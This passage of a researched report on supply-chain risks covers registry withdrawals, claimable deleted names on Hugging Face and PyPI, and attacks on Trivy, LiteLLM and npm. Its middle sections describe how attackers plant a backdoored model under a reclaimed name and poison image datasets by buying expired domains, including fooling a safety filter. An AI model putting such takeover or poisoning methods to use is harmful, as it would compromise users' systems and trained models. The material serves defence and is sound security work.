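Models that stay on the hub can change too. During the 17 weeks, 8.0% of models had at least one non-trivial update after their first upload. This figure is rough because Chen and colleagues identified updates partly by words such as "fix" in commit titles, which don't prove that the weights changed. Among base models, the share was about 28% (13,666 of 49,648). Only 1,899 repositories, 0.1% of the total, had updated the metadata field that points to a newer version, so a user who relies on that field to learn about changes will miss nearly all of them.

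### How registries soften a withdrawal

Besides limiting deletion, registries offer publishers gentler ways to discourage the use of a release. The same word can mean different things on different registries:

| Action | Install from a version range | Install of that exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecation on npm | May still deliver it, with a warning | Works, with a warning |
| Yanking on PyPI | Normally skips it | Works |
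| Yanking on crates.io | Skips it for new projects | Works if an existing lockfile lists it |
| Yanking on RubyGems | Can't deliver it | Fails, because yanking deletes the file |
| Deletion | Takes another version if one fits | Fails |

In *Could Rust have a left-pad incident?*, written shortly after that incident, edunham (2016) identified yanking as Rust's main protection because it removes no code, so existing projects keep building. On RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, yanking has removed the file itself since April 2015. RubyGems later required authors to contact its staff to yank versions more than 30 days old. In *Versions published more than 30 days ago cannot be deleted*, the maintainer rubyFeedback (2024) objected to remaining associated with old, buggy code. The registry's team replied that old versions are expected to have bugs, and that deleting them forces users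 to stop work instead of upgrading in their own time.

A redirect helps when an item has moved. Hugging Face sends requests for a renamed repository to its new address, but Runway's deletion left nothing to redirect to. Bitnami's users had to change their settings to reach the legacy archive. Redirects can also stop working or become dangerous if someone else claims the old name.

Storage costs can weaken these protections. In August 2026, piwheels, which builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, deleted files for the first time. According to piwheels' *Removing never-accessed files* (2026), it deleted only files from before 2026 that nobody had ever downloaded. It can remove a package's build for one version of Python and keep the others, so the same package version may install on one machine and fail on another.

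### When a removal is right

Some withdrawals should break builds, because a failed install is much better than a successful install of malware. PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 92% of them within 24 hours, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *PyPI exabyte year, one-person safety team*. Denbraver advises registry administrators to remove illegal or abusive content however many people use it. The same reasoning applies to models. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Stanford's report on LAION-5B recommended ending distribution of image generators trained on the dataset where feasible.

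Copyright claims and privacy law can also require a package to be removed. The forum thread *cargo purge package on crates.io* gives personal information and copyright violations as grounds for asking the crates.io team to remove a crate completely, because yanking it would leave the files available. A leaked password is a weaker reason for removal, because several hundred services are notified of each new Ruby package as soon as it appears. RubyGems therefore tells authors to change any exposed password even if they yank the package immediately.

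Items removed from one hub often reappear on another. Payment processors pressured the model-sharing site Civitai into banning models made to imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A copy's availability elsewhere therefore doesn't mean it is lawful or safe to use.

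Users can find it hard to tell why a package or model has disappeared. In June 2023, the maintainer of python-sonarqube-api deleted every release before 2.0.2 and then rewrote the version history in the source repository, which made it harder for users to compare releases. Woodruff and Challande point out that an attacker might do much the same to cover their tracks.

### Preparing for a failed download

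Bitnami's brownouts are worth imitating on a test system with an empty cache. A team can block one source at a time, then rebuild the service, restart it and add a new machine. The small company in the sample inventory would find that its email classifier keeps running while the hub repository is unavailable, but may fail at its next restart on a clean machine. Staff also see what the error looks like, so they are less likely to mistake a deleted repository for a login or licence problem.

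The company can then decide what to do about each item. A small package might be easy to replace or rewrite. An email classifier is harder to replace, because another model may put the same email in a different folder. To compare candidates, the company needs a set of emails labeled with the correct folders, which it should prepare while the original model is still available.

Chen and colleagues advise developers to keep local copies of critical base models where the licence permits it, though 28% of the popular models they sampled stated no licence. Each copy should have a note of its source, hash and licence, and the name of someone who will read the publisher's deprecation notices. Anyone who wants to put a copy of a withdrawn item back into service should first find out why the publisher or registry removed it.

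## Checking for abandoned names that someone else can claim

When a deleted name starts working again, a stranger may have claimed it. Names that a stranger could still claim, including web addresses on lapsed domains, usually show signs that a short script can look for, but the signs vary by case.

### Deleted and transferred models

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, call the problem on Hugging Face "model namespace reuse". They explain it with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model DentalAI/toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Diagnostic tools and open-source projects load the model by that name.

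In the deletion case, DentalAI deletes its organization from Hugging Face, which makes the name available again. Requests for its toothfAIry model return a 404 (not found) error until someone else registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry. Software that still uses the old reference then loads the new owner's files. The errors before the takeover at least give someone a reason to check the reference.

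The transfer case gives no such warning. A company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own namespace and deletes the old organization. Hugging Face then redirects requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry to Dentalligence/toothfAIry with an HTTP 307 response. Existing code keeps working, so nobody changes the name in it. If a stranger now registers DentalAI and creates a toothfAIry repository there, it takes precedence over the redirect, and the next download comes from the stranger. A request for one of the original commits wouldn't load the stranger's version, but few programs specify a commit.

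I expect the transfer case to last longer in real projects, since users have no reason to replace a name that works.

### The tests on cloud catalogues

A green check mark in Google's Vertex AI catalogue means Google has verified that a Hugging Face model can run there. Saraf and Balassiano searched the catalogue for models whose owners no longer existed on Hugging Face, and found several that still had the check mark. They registered one of the missing owners' names and uploaded a model under the old model's name. The new model contained a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker and lets them run commands on the victim's machine.

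When Vertex AI deployed the model, the two researchers got into the container running it. The container served only that deployment and had limited access to the rest of Google Cloud. They repeated the test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and got the same permissions as the endpoint, the service through which customers use the model. They described this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed the backdoor after each test.

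The tests show that the attack works, but not that criminals have used it. They also show that a catalogue's approval may cover very little. Google had checked that a model by that name would run, and a stranger's model can pass that check as easily as the original.

Kaggle's catalogue also listed several models with claimable names. On GitHub, Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of exposed repositories, including popular projects and projects from prominent organizations. Some repositories referred to deleted models, and others to transferred models, which still loaded normally.

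Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for orphaned models, those whose owner has gone, and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which stops customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. The scan helps, but it can miss a name that a stranger claims between two runs, and it doesn't protect anyone who downloads the model directly from Hugging Face.

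### What Hugging Face does with old names

Legit Security had raised the problem two years earlier, in October 2023, when it published an attack it named AIJacking. Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers “AI Jacking” Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023) describes the attack as a variant of RepoJacking, the takeover of old repository names. For the test in Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face*, the company renamed its own account from "high-rep-account" to "new-high-rep-account". Requests for the old name redirected correctly, but a new user could still register that name. According to The Information, Hugging Face replied that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets after a rename.

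That rule left gaps. In 2025, Saraf and Balassiano could still register names that Google and Microsoft had in their catalogues. On September 3, in the latest direct test of deleted names, they reported that the risk remained after they had discussed it with Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's public documentation doesn't make clear whether this has changed. *Repository Settings* explains who may rename or transfer a repository but has no rule for the name of a deleted account. In July 2026, a forum member answering *How to change your username* looked for the rules on renaming an organization. The member found documented redirects for single repositories, but no guarantee that an organization's old name would redirect or stay reserved.

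Until Hugging Face publishes a rule on reusing deleted namespaces, it is safest to treat all of them as claimable. Inactive accounts are a smaller worry. The hub neither removes them nor transfers their usernames, according to an undated reply to *Claiming inactive username*, apparently from Hugging Face staff.

### Deleted package names on PyPI

The security company JFrog found the same weakness on PyPI in 2024 and described it in *Revival Hijack*. JFrog's researchers published an empty package as version 1.0.0, deleted it, and then used another account to publish a different package under the same name as version 4.0.0. Python's installer, pip, listed 4.0.0 as an ordinary update and installed it without any warning that the owner had changed.

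JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted names that a stranger could register. Over 22,000 remained after it removed spam and malware and kept only packages with more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity. A package could pass the activity test with hardly any users, so the count is a better guide to how many names are free than to how many are worth stealing.

JFrog registered the most downloaded names itself in late May 2024 to protect them, and published empty packages under them. Three months later, these packages had almost 200,000 downloads. One package, jaydebeapi3, accounted for 178,359 of them, because a plug-in for the programming tool IntelliJ still recommended it five years after its deletion. JFrog believes the vast majority of downloads would have run an attacker's code. This is hard to know from download counts, which also include downloads by mirrors. But JFrog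 had numbered its packages 0.0.0.1 so that nobody with an old copy would receive them as an update, whereas an attacker would choose a high number to reach those people too.

One real attack followed this pattern. The owner of pingdomv3, a package for a website-monitoring service, published a last version to ask people to stop using it, then deleted the package on March 30, 2024. An account called Jinnis took the name almost immediately and published version 1.0.0, which had the same code as the original. On April 12, Jinnis added code that checked for Jenkins, an automated build system, and if it was present, ran whatever a remote server sent back. JFrog received nothing from the server, so the attacker's aim is unknown. PyPI removed the package and blocked the name.

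JFrog asked PyPI to ban the reuse of names altogether. PyPI replied that its community had discussed deletion since July 2022 without reaching a conclusion, that it warned owners before they deleted a project, and that nobody could replace an existing version. Protecting existing versions doesn't help much against an attacker who publishes a new one.

The situation was largely the same in March 2026, according to *Lock the Ghost* (2026) by CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team. PyPI routinely blocks the names of packages that it removes as malicious, but anyone can still claim the name of a package that its owner deleted. Owners can now archive a project instead, which lets them keep the name.

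CERT.at describes a recent takeover of umap, a deleted PyPI package, in which the new owner reused an old version number. PyPI's ban on reusing file names didn't prevent this because the first owner had uploaded only a source archive, and the new owner uploaded a prebuilt file, which has a different name.

PyPI had also kept the original file on its servers. The package manager uv records each file's direct address in its lockfile, so projects that had already locked the legitimate umap kept installing it. People downloaded that file more than 1,000 times after January 1, 2026, mostly through uv. These projects were safe only until someone regenerated the lockfile, which could then have recorded the new owner's file instead. Of the four package managers that CERT.at tested, only uv skipped the registry's index in this way. A successful build with uv therefore doesn't prove that anyone still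 owns a package's name.

### Expired domains behind datasets

Like LAION-5B, many image datasets contain only links and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The maintainers often can't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. But the links point to domains that their holders pay for only for a limited period, and anyone can buy a domain if its holder stops paying.

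*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could poison a dataset published as a list of image addresses and captions. Poisoning means planting examples that teach a model something wrong. The attacker buys an expired domain from the list and serves different images from the old addresses, so everyone who later downloads the dataset gets the new images. The captions stay the same because they are part of the published list, but the attacker can choose domains whose captions suit the purpose. This is called "split-view poisoning" because later users receive something different from what the maintainer saw at the same address.

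Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centers all failed to find it in both May and August 2022. They then calculated how many images an attacker could control by buying the best-value domains first. The table gives later figures, from 2023, for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
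|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of any of the ten datasets cost no more than $60 a year. That share of LAION-400M is about 41,000 images. In a test on their own machines, Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 of its images and trained a model on the altered dataset. In 60% of trials, the model misclassified the image they had targeted. In a second test, they got a safety filter to label a harmless target image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

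People were also still downloading these lists. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned only "not found" errors from them, and counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs of a real attack and found none. The one suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

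The proposed defence is to publish a content hash for every image. The user's download program hashes each image it receives and discards any that don't match. This stops split-view poisoning if the maintainer computed the hashes before any attack and the program checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them.

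Websites often change their images for harmless reasons, and a hash check rejects those images too. Resizing a picture, cropping it, or saving it with different compression changes its hash, even if it looks the same to a person. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M images from 2018 and downloaded them again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

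The maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, responded by publishing hashes, and img2dataset, the most popular download program, added an option to check them. The figures in the table therefore reflect the danger in 2022 and 2023. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no such hashes.

*Public Domain 12M* (2024) took the more thorough approach of having its maintainers store the images, which they can do because they chose images they understood to be in the public domain. Other projects still rely on the original links. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading images from Incidents1M, a dataset published as a list of links, and replacing each dead link with another from the list. The download program guards against incomplete files and error pages saved as images, but those precautions wouldn't by themselves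 catch a valid image from a domain's new owner.

### Checking your own references

The inventory already contains the names to check. For each Hugging Face reference, a script should request the repository without following redirects, then request the owner's page. The second request is needed because outsiders get a 404 error for private repositories as well as missing ones. If the owner still exists, a stranger can't take the name.

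Most package and model clients aren't suitable for finding abandoned names, because they follow redirects or use cached copies. They can also behave differently from a browser. The forum answer in *How to change your username* describes a 2022 case in which a browser followed a redirect to a renamed namespace but the Transformers library failed to load the model. The client is worth testing too, but a successful load doesn't show who owns the name.

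For each name, the check also needs a dated record of the owner and one known commit or file hash. Without it, a name that a stranger has already claimed looks normal.

| Reference | Sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face model | 404 for both the model and its owner | Deletion case; a stranger may be able to claim the name |
| Hugging Face model | 404 for the model, but the owner exists | The owner deleted it or made it private |
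| Hugging Face model | 307 to another owner, and 404 for the old owner | Transfer case; the name works but may be claimable |
| Hugging Face model | Normal reply, but the recorded commit is missing | A stranger may have claimed the name, or the owner rewrote the history |
| PyPI package | 404 for the project | Claimable, unless PyPI has blocked the name |
| PyPI package | Normal reply, but the owner has changed or the recorded files are missing from the index | Possible takeover, an agreed handover, or deleted releases |
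| Web address | Repeated lookups find no such domain | The domain has probably expired and may be for sale |
| Web address | The domain's registration is newer than the inventory entry | A new owner, or an old one who let it lapse and renewed |

Suppose the small company with the email service runs this check. The name of its translation model, set in a default argument, returns a 307 redirect to another owner, and the old owner's page is missing. The service still works and would pass a test. The company should confirm that the new location belongs to the original publisher and change the name in its code the same day. A 404 would take more work to fix, because the company would have to find a trustworthy copy or remove the reference.

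GitHub repositories need a similar check. GitHub normally redirects a renamed repository's old name to the new one until the old owner creates another repository under the old name. However, GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns that workflows calling an action in a renamed repository fail with "repository not found", which forces users to notice that the name has changed.

A package name that returns a 404 may never have existed. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found 104 package names that all five AI models it tested had invented. If an AI assistant wrote the line that names the package, possibly nobody has installed the package yet, and the right response is to delete the line before someone registers the name.

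Checking for missing names isn't enough by itself. Jinnis claimed pingdomv3 so soon after its deletion that even a daily check would probably not have found the name missing. A malware scan would also have found nothing for the next 13 days, because the code was identical to the original. Comparing the current owner with the recorded one would have revealed the takeover.

A name that disappears from a registry and returns is worth checking, though the cause is usually harmless. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a registry of MCP servers for 89 days and recorded 778 returns of vanished names. The vast majority came back with identical content, which suggests brief faults in the registry. The study had no data on who owned the names, so it can't rule out takeovers in the rest. An alert that compares the owner and content before and after an absence will produce far fewer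 false alarms than one that reports every absence.

### Reserving names permanently

A registry could prevent most of this by never letting anyone else register a name that has already been used. JFrog recommends this for PyPI, and *Child Thread*, a discussion of possible namespaces for Rust's registry, lists a ban on reclaiming names among its requirements.

Permanently reserving deleted names would hurt legitimate successors most. In *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?*, a developer had agreed with a maintainer to take over a project. The maintainer deleted it instead of adding the developer as an owner, because both assumed the name would become free. The developer then couldn't upload under the name, suspected that PyPI had kept it, and had to ask PyPI's support staff for help. Permanent reservation would create more such requests, and staff would have to distinguish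 honest successors from impostors.

A permanent ban on reusing deleted names could also let someone register thousands of good names, delete them, and leave them unusable forever. Services already try to keep names in circulation. GitHub, for example, prohibits people from reserving account names or holding them inactive for future use. Such rules also limit how far a company can protect itself by registering abandoned names, as JFrog did on PyPI.

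Registries have tried to limit these drawbacks by reserving only popular names, but a model with few downloads can still be essential to one hospital or company. A waiting period before reuse gives users of a deleted package time to notice that their builds fail, but it would have to be very long to protect the people who were still downloading jaydebeapi3 after five years. After a transfer, the wait wouldn't alert anyone, because the redirect would hide the problem throughout.

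Participants in the Rust discussion also considered giving each project a permanent, unique identifier that could never be transferred to a new owner. Users' files would record this identifier along with the project's name, so a new owner could take the old name without receiving the old owner's users. But existing references contain only names, so this would protect few of them until developers updated their tools and files.

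On balance, it seems right to permanently reserve any name that other people have used, with a manual process for successors who want to take it over. A successor who is refused can choose another name and announce it, but users of a reclaimed name may not know that it has changed hands. The case for reservation is strongest for redirects, because the hub still sends people through the old name. Unused names could be released for others to claim, which would remove much of the incentive to hoard them.

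Dataset maintainers don't have this option because they can't stop a registrar from selling an expired domain in their lists. They have to publish hashes or, where the law allows, keep the images themselves.

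## Judging the damage when trusted content is replaced

When someone publishes harmful content under a project's own name, whether they are its owner, a successor or a thief, the damage to a user depends on what the content did, how long it was available and what it could reach on the user's machines. Public download figures cover only a small part of this.

### Owners who turn on their users

In January 2022, the programmer Marak Squires sabotaged two of his own npm packages, colors and faker. The colors package adds color to terminal text and had over 20 million downloads a week. Its release 1.4.1 printed the word "LIBERTY" three times, then an endless stream of garbled characters. The faker package generates realistic data for testing, and its release 6.6.6 contained no working code. Squires had written in 2020 that he would no longer support large companies with unpaid work.

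Projects that accepted new releases automatically broke at their next install, including some that used Amazon's Cloud Development Kit. The damage was mostly lost time, because the releases stole nothing, the garbled output was obvious, and users could go back to an earlier version.

The postmark-mcp package was an MCP server on npm that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. An independent developer published it without Postmark's involvement. The first fifteen versions worked as users expected, but in September 2025, version 1.0.16 began sending a hidden copy of every email to an address outside the user's control. The emails still arrived, so neither the sender nor the recipient had a reason to investigate.

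Koi Security, which found the change, assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and estimated that about 300 organizations were affected. Nobody knows whether 20% is right, and one organization can account for many downloads. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept leaking email until users removed them. An affected company has to work out which messages its assistants sent while its copy was leaking email, since some may have contained passwords or customers' data.

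### A project handed to a stranger

By 2018, Dominic Tarr had lost interest in event-stream, an npm package with about 2 million downloads a week. A volunteer called right9ctrl offered to maintain it, and Tarr gave him the publishing rights. On September 9, right9ctrl released version 3.3.6, which depended on a new package called flatmap-stream. That package was harmless until October 5, when a new release added malicious code. The version number of event-stream stayed the same, so a project that pinned event-stream to 3.3.6 but had no lockfile could still receive the malicious release.

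The code targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app. Inside Copay, it tried to steal the keys to wallets holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. It had no visible effect in other programs. It went unnoticed for more than six weeks, until a developer looked into an odd warning about an outdated function.

By then, flatmap-stream had nearly 8 million downloads, almost all of them on machines where the code could do nothing. But Copay users could lose their savings even if they had never heard of npm. BitPay, Copay's developer, told users of the affected versions to assume that their keys were stolen and to move their money. Anyone who judged this incident by its download count would have overestimated the number of victims and looked for them among people who had downloaded the package instead of among Copay users.

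### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Attackers can steal credentials without the owner's cooperation. Many projects run the Trivy scanner in their automated builds through trivy-action, and these builds often have access to the passwords and tokens used to publish the project's software. After the attack of March 19, 2026, trivy-action's tags pointed to malicious commits that collected any secrets they could find on the build machine, then ran the real scan, so the build looked normal.

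Early reports counted 75 of 76 tags, and BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* (2026) credits that figure to the security company Socket. The Trivy project's own advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634*, confirms the count of 76 of 77. In both counts, only the tag 0.35.0 escaped. The project had turned on GitHub's immutable releases just before it published 0.35.0, one day after doing so for the scanner itself.

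The advisory also gives the times during which each component was dangerous:

| Component | Available (UTC) | Who was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4, program and images | March 19, 18:22 to about 21:42 | Users of 0.69.3 or earlier, or of an image by digest |
| trivy-action, 76 tags | March 19, about 17:43, to March 20, about 05:40 | Users of the tag 0.35.0, or of a safe full commit from after April 9, 2025 |
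| setup-trivy, all 7 tags | March 19, about 17:43 to about 21:44 | Users of a safe full commit |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | March 22, 15:43, to March 23, about 01:40 | Users of an image by digest |

The date in the second row matters because trivy-action calls another action, setup-trivy, to install the scanner. Before April 9, 2025, it called setup-trivy by a tag. A project that had pinned trivy-action to an older commit therefore got a clean trivy-action, which then fetched a malicious setup-trivy.

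The repair also broke workflows. The project deleted the hijacked tags, but GitHub then wouldn't let it reuse their names, so it published replacements with a "v" prefix. A workflow that still references 0.34.0 now fails until its owner changes the reference to v0.34.0.

Sources can disagree about who was exposed, especially in the first days. According to BoostSecurity Labs, Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, built and distributed backdoored copies of Trivy. According to the advisory, users of Homebrew's official version were safe because Homebrew builds Trivy from its source code, which never contained the malicious code. The advisory is more convincing because BoostSecurity Labs itself describes the attacker's commit as changing only the release workflow, so Homebrew would have had nothing malicious to build.

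Trivy had replaced its credentials after an earlier theft, but not all at once, which may have let the attacker keep access. LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface, ran Trivy in its build process. On March 24, someone used stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI with malware that collected passwords, access keys and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives Trivy as the suspected origin, and PyPI traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. Another Python package, telnyx, was compromised through the same chain of thefts.

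The two LiteLLM releases put different people at risk. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malware in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, so a developer who used the library in other ways was unaffected. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe from both because the image was built from pinned dependencies.

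### Two and a half hours or 46 minutes

According to PyPI, the malicious LiteLLM releases were first reported 1 hour 19 minutes after upload and quarantined 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. During that time, they had over 119,000 downloads. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and news reports such as InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave a similar figure of over 40,000.

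FutureSearch had assumed that PyPI quarantined the releases at 11:25 UTC. But its own engineer's log, in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, contradicts this. Put together with PyPI's figures, the log gives the following order of events on March 24:

- 10:39: Version 1.82.7 appears on PyPI, followed by 1.82.8 at 10:52.
- 10:58: The engineer's code editor starts an add-on tool, which brings in 1.82.8 as a transitive dependency.
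- 11:09: He forces his laptop to restart because it is running 11,000 processes. A bug in the malware made it launch copies of itself without end.
- 11:58: He downloads 1.82.8 from PyPI again, finds the malware still in it and emails PyPI.
- About 13:11: PyPI quarantines the releases, counting 2 hours 32 minutes from the first upload.

PyPI's first report, 79 minutes after 10:39, also came at 11:58. The 46-minute figure therefore covers less than a third of the exposure. LiteLLM's notice also understates the exposure. It describes the releases as live for "about 40 minutes", but further down warns everyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00. A company that searched its logs only up to 11:25 would have missed nearly two hours of dangerous installs.

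The malware could have stayed up longer without the bug. The engineer started investigating because his laptop froze, and at first his AI assistant insisted that the strange processes were harmless.

### Estimating exposure

Soon after an attack, there is often no count of malicious downloads. A rough estimate needs three numbers:

installs per hour × hours exposed × share of installs that take the newest release

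PyPI put LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installs a minute, or 102,000 an hour. The exposure lasted 2.53 hours. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and took the newest release. Using the middle of that range gives an estimate of 102,000 × 2.53 × 0.45, or about 116,000 downloads.

This is very close to the real count of 119,000, but that doesn't show the method is accurate, because PyPI calculated the 40–50% from the same count. FutureSearch's figures allow a slightly better test. In the first 46 minutes, installs of the malicious releases equaled about 60% of the normal number of installs (46,996 out of 78,200). Over the rest of the exposure, the share was about 40%. The fall may be partly due to FutureSearch's public warning at 12:02, or the normal rate may vary over the day. For a popular Python library, 30–60% therefore seems a reasonable starting range, though one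 incident is weak evidence for it.

The damage estimate also goes out of date. pepy.tech's *litellm* page shows 114 million downloads in the 30 days before early December 2026, or about 158,000 an hour. The same attack would now produce roughly 180,000 malicious downloads if people's habits haven't changed.

It is tempting to use a different figure for the share. FutureSearch found that 2,337 packages on PyPI list LiteLLM as a direct dependency, and that 2,054 of them (88%) did not exclude the bad versions:

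| What the package asked for | Packages | Could it get a bad version? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range with an upper limit above 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| A range with an upper limit below 1.82.7 | 74 | No |
| One exact safe version | 209 | No |

The 88% is a share of packages, so an abandoned experiment counts as much as a framework with a million users. A package that allows a bad version also doesn't force anyone to install it. Lockfiles that already recorded an earlier version probably explain much of why the share of installs was only about half as high. The 88% does show how little protection people get from the maintainers of the packages they install. A lockfile protects the project that keeps it, but not people who install that project as a library. FutureSearch didn't trace packages that depend on LiteLLM through another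 package, so more were open to the attack than it counted.

Even an exact download count doesn't give the number of infected machines. A build server that starts from an empty disk may download the same package fifty times a day, while most installs served by a pull-through cache go uncounted. PyPI Stats' *pydantic-ai-litellm* warns that its counts may include automated builds and mirrors, and a mirror copies a package without running it. FutureSearch treated 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as 23,142 environments where the malware ran, but download logs can't establish that. FutureSearch's own engineer made a test download in a sealed container at 11:58, and it infected nothing.

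A company usually cares more about its own odds. If it builds its software once a day at a random time and always takes the newest LiteLLM, the chance that the build fell within the 2 hours 32 minutes is 2.53/24, or about 11%. With 20 builds a day at random times, the chance that at least one did is about 89% (1 − 0.895^20). The company can then check its build logs to find out whether any did. A single infected build with access to the company's publishing token may do far more harm than a hundred infected test machines with no secrets on them, which may need little more than wiping.

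PyPI's exposure times also help explain the appeal of cooldowns, since even a one-day wait would have kept out both LiteLLM releases. The times can vary a lot. The bad telnyx releases stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes, although reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

The LiteLLM thief had to choose a package and upload the malware, but a worm does both automatically. It searches each machine it infects for publishing tokens, then adds itself to the packages those tokens can publish.

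A worm followed the Trivy theft within about a day. Eriksen (2026), in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, listed 47 infected npm packages and attributed them to the same attacker. *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (2026) reports that another worm reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI in 48 hours in May.

The larger August attack began on August 4, 2026, when an attacker used the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used npm package for storing data, to publish a malicious version 6.0.0. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) puts this release at 09:35 UTC. The first package infected by the worm itself appeared three minutes later. By 13:20, the attack had reached 444 packages, including 141 from the software company ServiceTitan and 28 from the data company Qlik. npm began removing bad releases at 10:39, about an hour after the first one, but at least two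 were still the newest version of their packages at 18:10.

The infected packages still worked normally. In keyv 6.0.0, the library's own code matched the previous test release, so an application built on it would have passed its tests. The worm ran during installation, before those tests could start. According to Microsoft, it stole credentials for npm, GitHub and several cloud services, then used them to fetch more secrets. It also added files to the victims' code repositories that could restart it when someone opened the project in Visual Studio Code or Claude Code. Opening a shared project could therefore infect the machine of a colleague who had never installed an infected package, so searching for bad packages isn't enough to find every infected machine.

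The first releases also appeared to have a sound origin. FutureSearch had argued that Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that lets a chosen build workflow publish without a long-lived token, would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. The keyv project used npm's version of this feature. The attacker added malicious files to the project's repository, and the project's release workflow published them with a valid attestation. As Likhith points out, an attestation can prove which commit a package was built from but not that anyone authorized the commit. Trusted publishing would still have made a stolen PyPI token much less useful against LiteLLM, but it offers little protection once an attacker controls the account that runs the workflow.

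Counts of infected packages vary widely. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) gives figures from two more security companies, SafeDep and Aikido:

| Who counted | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDep, checked in the registry | 79 | 353 |
| SafeDep, wider monitoring | 353 | 442 |
| Likhith, up to 13:20 UTC | 444 | 2,212 |
| Aikido, later | At least 868 | 1,381 |

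The counts differ partly because they were made at different times and with different levels of strictness. But Aikido lists more packages than Likhith and far fewer versions, so each list must be missing entries that the other has. A company should compare its lockfiles with several lists, and treat a match as stronger evidence than no match.

*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the most quoted figure. The two billion is the normal monthly download total for all versions of the affected packages, not a count of malicious installs. keyv alone has 154 million downloads a week, or about 915,000 an hour. npm returned users to version 5.6.0 after about 1 hour 40 minutes, which implies roughly 1.5 million downloads of keyv, across all versions, while 6.0.0 was the newest.

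Probably only a small share of installs took 6.0.0. Few people install keyv directly. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, it usually comes with the code checker ESLint, through two other packages that each set their own range of acceptable versions. A range such as ^5.0.0 doesn't accept 6.0.0. Each 1% of installs that accepted it would add about 15,000 malicious downloads, but there is no public figure for the percentage. The worm's other releases were mostly small "patch" updates, which ranges usually accept, so the share may have been much higher for those packages.

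Attacks continued in the following weeks. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in early September, Aikido found four new npm releases containing a worm that researchers had already documented. In October, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026) described another case in version 0.5.144 of the tensorlake package.

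The attack on September 23 hit MemOS, an open-source system that gives AI agents a memory, through one package on npm and one on PyPI, as Zanki (2026) reported the same day in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*. The malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC, according to 林 (2026) in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*. On npm, the attacker alternated malicious versions (0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25) with normal ones. A user could have been infected by one update and have a clean version after the next, so the current version number can't be used to tell whether a machine was ever exposed.

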